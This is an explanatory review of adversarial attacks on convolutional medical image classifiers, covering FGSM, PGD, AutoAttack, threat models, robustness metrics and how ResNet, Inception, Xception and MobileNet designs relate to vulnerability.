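# How CNN Architecture Affects the Accuracy of Medical Image Classifiers Under Attack: ResNet, Inception, Xception and MobileNet

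## Medical image classifiers and the attacks made on them

A medical image classifier is a program that assigns a diagnosis label to a picture of part of the body, such as a photograph of a mole or a chest X-ray. Most are convolutional neural networks, which developers usually build by adapting a standard architecture (a layout of layers and connections) such as ResNet, Inception, Xception or MobileNet to medical images. On some tasks these classifiers do about as well as specialists, yet small deliberate changes to an image can make them fail. An image altered for that purpose is called an adversarial example. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) built three classifiers on ResNet-50, a 50-layer ResNet. The classifiers correctly labelled between 87.6% and 94.9% of unaltered test images, but 0% of altered copies that looked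 the same to a human eye.

Published studies disagree on whether another architecture would have lost less accuracy, partly because the studies differ in their targets, the strength of their attacks, and how they define a successful attack.

### From image to label

A digital image is a grid of numbers: one brightness value per pixel in a greyscale X-ray, three (red, green and blue) in a colour photograph. Litjens, Kooi and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey on Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, describe what a convolutional network does with that grid. A kernel, which is a small block of weights, slides across the image. At each position the network multiplies the pixel values under the kernel by the weights and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, the feature map, with high values wherever the kernel's pattern occurs. For kernel number k,

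Xₖ = σ(Wₖ ∗ X + bₖ)

where X is the incoming grid, Wₖ the kernel, ∗ the sliding multiplication (convolution), bₖ a constant and σ a simple non-linear function, for instance one that sets negative values to zero. The next layer applies its own kernels to these feature maps, and so on through the network. Because one kernel serves every position, the network needs no separate detector for a lesion in the upper left and a lesion in the lower right. Pooling layers shrink the maps along the way by keeping only the largest or the average value in each small neighbourhood.

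The last layer produces one score z per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Scores of 2 for "benign" and 0 for "malignant" become probabilities of 88% and 12%, and the program outputs "benign". During training, a loss function measures the error. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the true class, so the loss is near zero when p is high. The training program calculates how the loss would change with each weight, shifts all the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over many small batches of images. An attacker can hold the weights fixed and use nearly the same calculation to find how the loss changes with each pixel. This is the input gradient, and most attacks start from it.

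### Fine-tuning on medical images

Medical image datasets are small by the standards of computer vision, so developers usually start with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled everyday photographs, and fine-tune it by continuing the training on medical images. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, fine-tuned seven architectures in a typical way. They replaced the final layer, which scored ImageNet's categories, with one that had an output for each diagnosis. They resized every image to 299 × 299 pixels and trained all the weights, not only the new ones, for 50 passes through the training images, with smaller weight updates in the last ten. They also applied small random rotations and shifts to the images to discourage memorisation. Average test accuracy across the seven networks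 was 87.3% on skin lesions, 95.8% on retinal scans and 98.4% on chest X-rays.

Habit plays a large part in which network researchers start from. Litjens and colleagues noted that the landmark medical studies of the time all used Inception v3, and they could not tell whether it was the better design or just the default in popular software. Nearly all successful medical classifiers start from a handful of public ImageNet networks, as Finlayson and colleagues pointed out in 2018, so an attacker can often guess the architecture and download the same starting weights.

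### The public datasets

The same few datasets recur throughout the research. The sizes below for the skin, retinal and chest X-ray sets come from Hirano and colleagues, and those for the two cancer sets come from *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Avesta and colleagues, 2023).

| Dataset | Contents | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2018 | 10,015 photographs of skin lesions | 7 |
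| Retinal OCT | 109,309 cross-section scans of the retina | 4 |
| Chest X-ray (pneumonia) | 5,856 X-rays | 2 |
| LIDC-IDRI | 1,018 chest CT scans with 2,600 lung nodules | 2 (malignant or not) |
| CBIS-DDSM | 1,696 breast lesions from 1,566 patients | 2 (malignant or not) |

Two other common datasets are Kaggle Diabetic Retinopathy, which holds photographs of the retina, each graded for severity, and ChestX-ray14, which holds chest X-rays labelled for a range of findings. Finlayson and colleagues turned both into two-class tasks, separating retinopathy of grade 2 or worse from anything milder, and collapsed lung from "no finding".

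Interpreting a classifier's accuracy therefore requires knowing how many images of each class were used, as well as the dataset's name. Hirano's group used only 11,200 of the 109,309 retinal scans, in equal numbers per class. In the skin set, 6,705 of the 10,015 images show ordinary moles and 115 show dermatofibroma, a harmless growth, so a program that answered "mole" every time would score 67%. An accuracy of 60% under attack is below that score, but well above the 25% that giving the same answer every time would score on a balanced set of four classes.

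### Who would alter a medical image

In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, a policy article in *Science*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) argued that health care gives many people a reason to attack classifiers. Their main case is American medical insurance, where providers want to maximise payments, insurers want to minimise them, and software increasingly checks the claims. If an insurer paid for the removal of a mole only when a classifier labelled its photograph malignant, a dishonest dermatologist could submit a photograph of another patient's melanoma. If the insurer then started checking that each image belonged to the right patient, the dermatologist could instead alter the genuine photograph imperceptibly. A company running a drug trial could do the same to the scans taken after treatment if regulators came to accept a classifier's reading as the measure of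 success. The 2018 paper describes a hypothetical insurer that must pay for eye surgery whenever a classifier confirms retinopathy, and that alters mildly positive images to reduce the number of operations.

These people need access to the image file between the camera and the classifier, which a dermatologist or a trial company already has, but they do not need to break into the classifier or the hospital's computers. They also need a way to work out which change to make, using either the network itself or a substitute network. Human review offers limited protection, because an attacker can pick borderline cases on which specialists already disagree. Finlayson and colleagues suggested that cameras and scanners store a digital fingerprint of each image at capture, so that investigators could later detect tampering.

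These scenarios are hypothetical. The 2019 *Science* paper reported no known attack of this kind in health care, though it described cruder manipulation, such as billing for a costlier service than the one performed, as rampant. A fraudster who can succeed with false billing codes has little reason to attack a classifier. Even without fraudsters, the attacks are worth studying because a deliberate search for the worst case can find rare failures that random testing is likely to miss. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) observes that random testing can hardly distinguish a system that fails once in a billion cases from one that never fails, since a million random trials would expose the fault less than 0.1% of the time.

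In every scenario above, someone changes an image after the network has finished training. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, a review of machine learning in radiology, classifies this as evasion and distinguishes it from data poisoning, in which the attacker plants altered images in the training set. Poisoning requires different remedies, and the discussion below covers only evasion.

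### The perturbation budget

Researchers who test a classifier's robustness have to state what the attacker is allowed to do, because an attacker with no limits could paint over the whole image. Carlini and colleagues call this statement the threat model and divide it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

An attacker may aim for any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). With two classes, these are the same. Real attackers tend to want only one kind of error. The dermatologist, for example, wants benign moles classified as malignant and gains nothing from the reverse. Most published accuracy figures count both kinds of error equally.

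For capabilities, the usual limit is the perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, then

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

With a budget of 2/255, a pixel of brightness 100 may end anywhere from 98 to 102, and every pixel may change at once. This is an L∞ limit. Some studies instead cap the overall length of the change (L2), and a limit of one kind does not convert directly into the other. Carlini's group conceded that such limits match real threats poorly, but defended them by arguing that a network that fails under such a tight limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

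### FGSM and PGD

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its true label, θ the network's weights and L the loss. The input gradient ∇ₓL has one number per pixel value, positive where brightening the pixel would raise the loss and negative where darkening it would. The sign function reduces each number to its direction, +1 or −1, so FGSM moves every pixel up or down by the full budget in a single step.

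Goodfellow's group explained why such small changes can do so much harm. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the attack changes each input by ε and so shifts the score by ε × m × n. A colour image of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 values. If, for illustration, the average weight size is 0.001 and each value changes by 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, the score moves by about 1.05, enough to lower the probability of "benign" from 65% to 39%. Real networks are not linear, but the group argued that they behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

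Where the loss does curve, one long step may overshoot or head the wrong way. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test, takes many short ones. In the notation of Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, slightly simplified,

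xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)))

where xₜ is the image after t steps, α is the step size and Π is the projection: any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value goes back to the nearest permitted one. The attack computes the gradient afresh at each step, from the image as it then stands. With ε = 2 and α = 1, a pixel of 100 that the gradient keeps pushing upward goes to 101, to 102, and then stays there. In practice the program also clips values to the valid range, 0 to 255 for an ordinary image file. PGD often starts from a random point within the budget. Mądry's group ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several small images and found that the final losses clustered closely, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

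Joel and colleagues used PGD to attack cancer classifiers built on VGG16, an older and simpler architecture. At a budget of 0.004, accuracy fell from 75.4% to 25.6% on lung CT, from 76.4% to 23.9% on mammograms and from 92.4% to 7.65% on brain MRI. The classes were balanced, so all three networks ended far below the 50% expected from random guessing. PGD was also more effective than FGSM in their tests. Carlini and colleagues warned against relying on FGSM alone, since a network can withstand it and still fail against a stronger attack.

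### What AutoAttack adds

PGD can fail too, and when it does, the network looks more robust than it is. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced many failures to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. When a network gives its chosen class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. This is one form of gradient masking. Dividing all the scores by a constant restores the gradient without changing any label.

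Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings, so that nobody has to tune them. Two are versions of PGD that begin with large steps and halve them when progress stalls. One of these keeps the cross-entropy loss; the other uses a new loss based on

−(z_y − largest other score) / (largest score − third-largest score)

in which z_y is the score of the true class. Multiplying every score by ten leaves this ratio unchanged, so overconfidence cannot hide the gradient. FAB, the third attack, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The last, Square Attack, ignores gradients and tries random changes, up to 5,000 of them. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

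Croce and Hein applied this set of attacks to 49 published defences without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than published for all but one defence, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13. One network had a published robust accuracy of 66.9%. It scored 69.6% under the cross-entropy attack alone, which would have supported the published figure, but only 26.9% under the full set.

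AutoAttack's new loss uses the third-largest class score, and the targeted version in the standard set of attacks also uses the fourth-largest. A two-class pneumonia classifier has neither score, so any study that reports AutoAttack results for one must have changed or dropped part of the attack.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network and its weights, and so can compute the input gradient directly. FGSM and PGD in their basic form are white-box attacks. Carlini and colleagues recommend evaluating networks in this setting because a network that withstands a fully informed attacker will also withstand a less informed one, but the reverse does not hold.

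A query-based attack requires only that the attacker can submit images and see the classifier's output. If the classifier returns probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing pixels slightly and measuring how the probabilities change. If it returns only a label, the attack still works but takes many more queries. A query-based attack should be less effective than a white-box one; if it is more effective, gradient masking is the likely reason.

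In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the altered image on their own network, the surrogate, and submits it to the target, hoping that both make the same mistake. Finlayson and colleagues tried this in 2018 with a separately trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Accuracy fell to 0.01% on retinal photographs, 15.1% on chest X-rays and 37.9% on skin lesions, compared with 0% for the white-box version of the same attack. The attacker may not need medical images. *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* reports that patterns computed from everyday photographs usually work as well as those computed from medical images.

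Many papers call both query-based and transfer attacks "black-box", although the two require quite different things of the attacker. *Physical AI (2026)*, a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, cautions that success rates under different threat models are not directly comparable.

### Four measures on ten images

Even under one threat model, the same attack can produce several different headline numbers. For example, a hypothetical classifier might label each of ten test images as mole (N), melanoma (M) or keratosis (K).

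| Image | True label | Label before attack | Label after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | N | N | N |
| 2 | N | N | N |
| 3 | M | M | M |
| 4 | N | N | M |
| 5 | N | N | K |
| 6 | M | M | N |
| 7 | M | M | N |
| 8 | K | K | N |
| 9 | K | N | N |
| 10 | M | N | K |

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after the attack. If the network labels images 1 to 8 out of ten correctly before the attack, and only images 1 to 3 after it, its clean accuracy is 80% and its robust accuracy is 30%.

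Attack success rate has more than one definition. Carlini and colleagues note that papers often, but not always, require the original image to have been classified correctly. If only the eight correctly classified images count, the attack succeeded on five of them, or 62.5%. If every wrong label after the attack counts as a success, images 9 and 10 are included and the rate is seven of ten, or 70%.

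Hirano and colleagues define the fooling rate as the share of all images whose predicted label changes after the attack, regardless of the true label. Here the labels changed for images 4 to 8 and for image 10, which went from one wrong label to another. That is six of the ten images, so the fooling rate is 60%.

Which architecture looks better can depend on the measure used. Suppose a second network classifies six of the ten images correctly before the attack and three after it. Its robust accuracy is also 30%, but the attack's success rate among correctly classified images is 50%, compared with 62.5% for the first network. The lower success rate makes the second network look more robust, even though it classifies no more attacked images correctly and gets fewer clean ones right.

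The success rate of a targeted attack also needs a baseline. In Hirano's skin data, about 65% of images received the label "mole" without any attack, so a 70% success rate for an attack aimed at that label would be only about five percentage points above the baseline.

### Converting budgets between pixel scales

Image files store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, but software usually rescales the values before the network receives them, and papers often quote ε on the rescaled range. Multiplying ε by 255 and dividing by the width of that range converts it back to steps. An ε of 0.01 is therefore about 2.6 steps (2.6/255) on a scale from 0 to 1, which has a width of 1, and about 1.3 steps (1.3/255) on a scale from −1 to 1, which has a width of 2.

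| Quoted ε | Steps out of 255, if pixels run from 0 to 1 | Steps out of 255, if pixels run from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.02 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| 0.031 | 7.9 | 4.0 |

Some software divides pixel values by their standard deviation instead. If the pixels ran from 0 to 1 beforehand, ε times that standard deviation times 255 gives the budget in 8-bit steps. With a standard deviation of 0.25, an ε of 0.01 is 0.6 of a step. Saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file erases any change of less than half a step, because every pixel rounds back to its old value, so an attack that small works only when the altered values are fed straight into the network.

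Readers can sometimes infer the scale from the figures. Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022) tested budgets from 0.01 to 10 in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*. On a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 1 would let the attacker replace the whole image, so their larger values must be on a wider scale. Hirano and colleagues set their budgets as a percentage of the images' average norm. For L∞ attacks, the norm is the brightest value in an image. This averages 237 in their skin photographs, so a budget of 4% is about 9.5/255.

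## How the building blocks of each network could affect its vulnerability

ResNet, Inception, Xception and MobileNet differ in how their layers connect and in how many weights each layer has. Either difference could in principle change the input gradient.

### The four layouts

Much of the variety in these building blocks comes from attempts to reduce the weights and computation that convolution requires. A standard 3 × 3 convolutional layer with 256 input channels (feature maps) and 256 output channels needs a separate kernel for each pair of input and output channels, for a total of 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 = 589,824 weights.

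ResNet consists of residual blocks. If x stands for the feature maps that enter a block and F for the few convolutional layers inside it, the block's output is

y = x + F(x)

The added x bypasses the layers of F through a shortcut called the residual connection. According to *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced the design, the shortcut needs no extra weights. The layers in F only have to learn a correction to x, and if they output zero, the block passes its input on unchanged. In ResNet-50, F first reduces 256 channels to 64 with a 1 × 1 convolution, which combines the channels at each position separately. It then applies 3 × 3 filters to the 64 channels and expands the result back to 256. This "bottleneck" has 69,632 weights.

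An Inception module sends its input through several parallel branches. One branch applies 1 × 1 filters, others apply 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 filters, and the module stacks all the resulting maps for the next layer. The network can therefore respond to small and large patterns at the same depth. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), which introduced Inception v3, replaced 5 × 5 filters with two successive layers of 3 × 3 filters, which cover the same area with 18 weights per pair of channels instead of 25.

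*Xception* (Chollet, 2016) treats Inception as a midpoint between ordinary and depthwise separable convolutions. If every branch of an Inception module uses 3 × 3 filters, the module is equivalent to a 1 × 1 convolution followed by 3 × 3 convolutions that each process only their own segment of the channels. An ordinary convolution has one segment, an Inception module has three or four, and Chollet's extreme version has one for every channel. This version is almost identical to a depthwise separable convolution, which filters each channel with a single 3 × 3 kernel and then mixes the channels with a 1 × 1 convolution. For 256 input and 256 output channels, the filtering uses 2,304 weights and the mixing uses 65,536. The total of 67,840 is 8.7 times fewer than in an ordinary 3 × 3 convolution.

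Xception still has almost as many weights as Inception v3. It has 36 convolutional layers in 14 modules, with residual connections around all but the first and last modules. Chollet measured its accuracy on ImageNet at 79.0%, compared with 78.2% for Inception v3.

MobileNetV2 uses the same depthwise filters to make a network small enough for a phone. Sandler, Howard and colleagues (2018), in *MobileNetV2*, reversed ResNet's bottleneck. Their inverted residual block expands a narrow set of channels, filters the wide set depthwise, and shrinks it again. The shortcut joins the narrow ends, and no non-linear function follows the final shrinking step, because it would destroy information there. Blocks that reduce the resolution have no shortcut, because their input and output differ in size (*A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models*, 2021). A block that expands 64 channels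 to 384 and back has 52,608 weights. With ordinary 3 × 3 filters, the middle layer alone would need 1,327,104.

| Network | Basic unit | Residual connections | 3 × 3 filters act on | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Shrink, filter, expand | Between wide layers | All channels of the shrunken layer | 25.6 million |
| Inception v3 | Parallel branches, outputs stacked | None | All channels in a branch | 23.6 million |
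| Xception | Depthwise separable convolutions | Around 12 of 14 modules | One channel at a time | 22.9 million |
| MobileNetV2 | Expand, filter, shrink | Between narrow layers | One channel at a time | About 4 million |

### How far an attack can raise the loss

The input gradient gives a rough estimate of the damage an attack can do to any of these networks. Write gᵢ for the gradient at pixel value i and δᵢ for the attacker's change to that value. For small changes,

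L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

The budget keeps each δᵢ between −ε and +ε. A term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, and it then equals ε|gᵢ|. Adding up the terms gives the largest possible rise in the loss:

ΔL ≈ ε Σᵢ |gᵢ|

FGSM makes this change. Random noise of the same size has far less effect, because its signs do not match the gradient's and most of the terms cancel.

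The sum runs over every pixel value, so image size matters. ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 normally take colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, which have 150,528 values. Inception v3 and Xception normally take 299 × 299 images, which have 268,203. If the gradient averages 0.001 in size, like the weights in the earlier linear model example, and ε is again 1/255, the loss rises by 0.59 for the smaller image and 1.05 for the larger. Since the loss is −log p, a network that gave the true class a probability of 90% would drop to about 50% with the smaller image and 31% with the larger.

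This comparison assumes that the average gradient is the same at both sizes, which is probably wrong. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, noted that networks start training with smaller weights where a neuron has more inputs, which keeps signals at roughly the same strength from layer to layer. With d input values, the gradient at each one then scales as 1/√d, so the sum over all d grows as √d instead of d. Going from 224 to 299 pixels would therefore raise the estimate from 0.59 to about 0.79, not 1.05.

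The group proved this for untrained networks, then tested whether it also holds after training. They enlarged the 32 × 32 photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten classes, to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained a similar network at each size. Clean accuracy stayed the same, but the summed gradient grew as √d and vulnerability rose with it. Adversarial training, which creates attacked images during training and teaches the network to label them correctly, weakened the effect and at high strength removed it.

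Their proof also implies that, before training, the summed gradient depends on image size and hardly at all on how the layers are arranged. If this also held after training, the choice among the four designs would matter little when all of them received images of the same size, as they did when Hirano's group resized every image to 299 × 299. But the proof does not cover networks with residual connections, which include ResNet, Xception and MobileNetV2, although the researchers behind the proof expected the principle to extend to them. Training can also change each design's gradients differently.

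A larger gradient does not always mean that a label is easier to change, because rescaling a network's scores changes the gradient without changing any labels. A comparison of architectures therefore has to measure how often attacks change the label, as well as the size of the gradients.

### Eighteen ImageNet networks in 2018

In an early comparison on this scale, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tested 18 ready-made ImageNet networks from seven families, including five versions of Inception, three ResNets and three first-generation MobileNets. All had ordinary training. For each network, they used a repeated form of FGSM to search for the smallest pixel change that would force a randomly chosen wrong label. A network that requires a larger change is more robust.

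Networks of the same family needed similar changes even when their sizes differed widely, and the group concluded that architecture matters more than size. They also found a trade-off with accuracy. Among the networks with the best combinations of the two, the smallest successful change followed

change ≈ 0.062 + 0.029 × ln(error rate)

on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. AlexNet, a simple eight-layer network from 2012 with 56.9% accuracy, comes out at 0.038, or 9.6/255. NASNet, the most accurate of the 18 at 82.7%, comes out at 0.011, or 2.8/255. Simon-Gabriel's group observed something that may help to explain this: in their networks, the last few points of clean accuracy came with a large increase in the input gradient.

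One MobileNet, with half the usual number of channels, did not fit the trade-off. Its accuracy was 59.1%, close to AlexNet's, yet it was among the most vulnerable by every measure of distortion. Image size cannot be the reason, since this version takes images of only 160 × 160 pixels.

An attack's success rate can also mislead. In one test, Su and colleagues required the attack to push the wrong class's score 40 units above all others, and it almost never succeeded against this MobileNet. The network looked highly robust only because its scores covered a narrower range than those of other networks, which made a lead of 40 harder to reach.

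Because these networks were ready-made, they differed in training method and image size as well as architecture. The study can show that MobileNets were vulnerable, but not whether the cause was separable filters, low capacity or training.

### Changing one component at a time

A better test changes one component, keeps the number of weights fixed, and retrains the network. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) did this in *RobArch* with more than 150 networks, nearly all variants of ResNet-50 with about 26 million weights. They trained each network on ImageNet with a fast form of adversarial training, which uses one-step FGSM attacks, and then attacked it with ten steps of PGD at a budget of 4/255. The figures below are a selection of their results.

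| Change to ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 × 3 filters in 2 groups of channels | 57.3% | 32.1% |
| 3 × 3 filters in 4 groups | 56.3% | 31.5% |
| 3 × 3 filters in 8 groups | 56.5% | 30.1% |
| Depthwise 3 × 3 filters | 55.2% | 30.5% |
| Inverted blocks (fourfold expansion) in all four stages | 47.7% | 25.3% |
| Inverted blocks in the first two stages only | 55.8% | 30.8% |
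| Each block also receives the output of the block before last | 55.9% | 30.7% |
| Smooth activation function (SiLU) | 58.2% | 34.1% |
| Less shrinking of the image in the first layers | 57.1% | 33.1% |

Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. When the same group trained the unmodified ResNet-50 three times in a later paper, this measure had a standard deviation of 0.15 points. The training settings matter much more. When the group lowered the budget of the training attacks from 5/255 to 2.5/255, the robust accuracy of the standard ResNet-50 fell from 30.4% to 25.3%, a drop as large as that from the worst layout change in the table.

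Unlike most medical classifiers, these networks all had adversarial training. The experiments can show whether a component limits the robustness a network can learn, but a component that makes no difference here might still affect robustness after ordinary training.

### Residual connections and the path of the gradient

The case against residual connections starts from the way gradients travel backwards. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016) showed that signals can pass directly from any block to any other, in both directions. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, wrote out what this means for an attacker. For three blocks in a row, with z₀ entering the first and z₃ leaving the last,

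∂L/∂z₀ = ∂L/∂z₃ · (1 + F₃′)(1 + F₂′)(1 + F₁′)

where F′ is the rate at which a block's inner layers respond to their input. Each 1 comes from a shortcut. If, to simplify, every F′ were 0.1, three plain layers would pass on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of the gradient, and three residual blocks would pass on 1.33 times the gradient.

Multiplying out the brackets gives eight terms, one for each route through or around the blocks. Wu's group found that the routes along the shortcuts are the most useful to an attacker. They multiplied every F′ by a factor below 1 to make the attack rely more on the shortcuts, and called this the skip gradient method. With a factor of 0.5 and a budget of 16/255, images altered to fool a ResNet-152 also fooled an Inception v3 in 44.8% of cases, compared with 26.6% for ordinary PGD.

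That result concerns ResNet as the surrogate and does not show that a ResNet is an easier target than a network without shortcuts. The follow-up paper *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024) similarly claims that shortcuts make it easy to generate attacks that transfer. Su's comparison provides a counterexample even for surrogates, because the attacks that transferred best came from VGG networks, which have no shortcuts.

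There is little evidence on whether residual connections make ResNet itself easier to attack, and most of it suggests they don't. In Su's study, the networks with the best combinations of accuracy and robustness included ResNet-152 and Inception-ResNet-v2, which adds residual connections to Inception's branches. They included none of the four Inception networks without residual connections. Peng and colleagues added connections to ResNet-50 so that each block received the outputs of two to five earlier blocks, and robust accuracy stayed between 29.4% and 30.7%. Removing the residual connections would be a more direct test, but it harms the network in other ways. When Chollet removed them from Xception, the network learned more slowly and ended up less accurate, though the training settings suited the original version better.

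### Separable filters and the inverted block

The argument that separable filters are fragile comes from work on compressing networks. In *Learning Robust and Lightweight Model through Separable Structured Transformations*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2021) argued that pruning weights or factorising a layer into smaller pieces tends to give it a high condition number, which is the ratio between the most and the least that the layer can stretch an input. Their argument was about fully connected layers, where every input feeds every output, but a depthwise separable convolution is also a factorised layer. For each input channel, an ordinary layer with 256 outputs can apply 256 unrelated 3 × 3 kernels, whereas the separable version can only apply 256 multiples of one kernel.

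The condition number does not fully explain adversarial vulnerability. An attacker benefits from the largest stretch a layer applies to a change in its input, and the condition number can be high even when that stretch is not large. For example, a layer that completely ignores some directions of its input has an infinite condition number, yet it may not amplify any change.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2021) tested this more directly in *Generalized Depthwise-Separable Convolutions for Adversarially Robust and Efficient Neural Networks*. They adversarially trained several networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with 100 steps of PGD at 8/255.

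| Network | Size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 42.6 MB | 82.4% | 51.6% |
| ResNet-18, filters approximated after training | 29.1 MB | 81.2% | 51.0% |
| MobileNetV1 | 12.3 MB | 79.9% | 49.1% |
| MobileNetV2 | 8.5 MB | 79.6% | 48.6% |
| ResNet-18 rebuilt with separable filters | 5.5 MB | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| ResNet-20, ordinary filters | 6.4 MB | 74.8% | 47.0% |

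Rebuilding ResNet-18 with separable filters lowered its robust accuracy by three points, but it also made the network almost eight times smaller. ResNet-20, which has ordinary filters and is about as small as the rebuilt network, had even lower robust accuracy. The drop is therefore more likely due to lost capacity than to the type of filter.

The second row of the table shows the paper's method, generalized depthwise separable convolution, which allows each channel several kernels instead of one. Any 3 × 3 kernel can be built from nine independent 3 × 3 patterns, so nine per channel can reproduce an ordinary layer exactly, but this saves no weights. With an average of three per channel, the layer of 256 channels would need 203,520 weights. The method starts from an adversarially trained network, breaks each layer's kernels down into patterns ranked by importance, and drops the least important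 until the error reaches a set limit. The approximated ResNet-18 ran at 104 images per second on a small processor, compared with 28 for the original, and lost 0.6 points of robust accuracy. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 lost 1.7 points, from 31.9% to 30.2%. A factorised layer can evidently be robust if it stays close enough to a robust original, but this does not show that a network built from separable filters would learn equally well from the start.

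*RobArch* comes closer to settling whether separable filters make a network less robust. Peng and colleagues gave ResNet-50 depthwise filters and widened its layers to keep the number of weights constant. Robust accuracy barely changed (30.5%, against 30.4%), so separable filters did no measurable harm at equal size.

The inverted block did worse in the same study. When the group used it throughout the network, accuracy under attack fell by five points and clean accuracy by eight. However, the group's version kept ordinary 3 × 3 filters in the expanded layer, where they are so resource-intensive that the group had to narrow the first stage to 16 channels between blocks. MobileNetV2 avoids this with depthwise filters, so the result may reflect the narrow layers more than the inverted order.

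Comparisons of whole networks suggest the same conclusion. After the same training, MobileNetV2 had a robust accuracy of 21.9%, and ResNet-18, which has three times as many weights, had 24.6%. EfficientNet-B0, which like MobileNetV2 consists of inverted blocks with depthwise filters, reached 26.9% with only 5 million weights. ShuffleNet V2, which also uses depthwise filters, scored 50.0% on clean images and 0.01% under attack. That looks like a known failure of fast adversarial training, in which a network learns to resist only one-step attacks, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the filters.

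### Parallel branches

An Inception module concatenates its branches' outputs rather than averaging them, and the next layer can give any branch a large weight. This weakens the argument that the branches smooth a network's response, which relies on an analogy with averaging. If branches with different filter sizes make different errors, a change that misleads one might leave the others unaffected. However, the input gradient is the sum of the gradients through all the branches, so a white-box attack that uses it already accounts for any disagreement between them.

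No study discussed here trained the same network with and without branches of different sizes, and *RobArch* includes neither Inception nor Xception, but Chollet's equivalence allows an indirect test. Since a simplified Inception module is a 1 × 1 convolution followed by 3 × 3 filters on separate groups of channels, ResNet-50 with grouped filters is close to a residual network with parallel branches of a single filter size. Robust accuracy rose by 1.7 points with two groups and by 1.1 with four, but fell slightly with eight. ResNeXt-50, a published design with 32 groups and about as many weights as ResNet-50, reached 33.1%. Splitting the channels may therefore bring a modest benefit. Any further benefit from mixing filter sizes is untested, and Su's results for the plain Inception networks give no reason to expect a large one.

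### Activation functions and the first layers

The larger gains in *RobArch* came from details that do not distinguish the four designs. Changing the activation function, the simple non-linear step after each convolution, from ReLU to SiLU added 3.6 points. ReLU, the standard choice, sets negative values to zero, which gives its curve a sharp corner at zero. SiLU follows a similar curve without the corner, which probably gives adversarial training more useful gradients. Keeping only one of the three activations in each block lowered robust accuracy to between 22.2% and 28.2%.

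The first layers matter too. ResNet-50 halves the width and height of the image twice before its first residual block. Moving the second halving into that block added 2.7 points.

Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, combined the most useful changes. They redistributed the layers to make the network deeper and narrower, delayed the shrinking of the image, switched to SiLU, and added squeeze-and-excitation units, which strengthen or weaken whole channels depending on the image. With full adversarial training, the new network kept 44.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 35.0% for ResNet-50, which has as many weights. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 70.2% compared with 63.9%. Su's group had found that more accurate networks were more fragile after ordinary training, but among networks with adversarial training, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack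 generally rose together.

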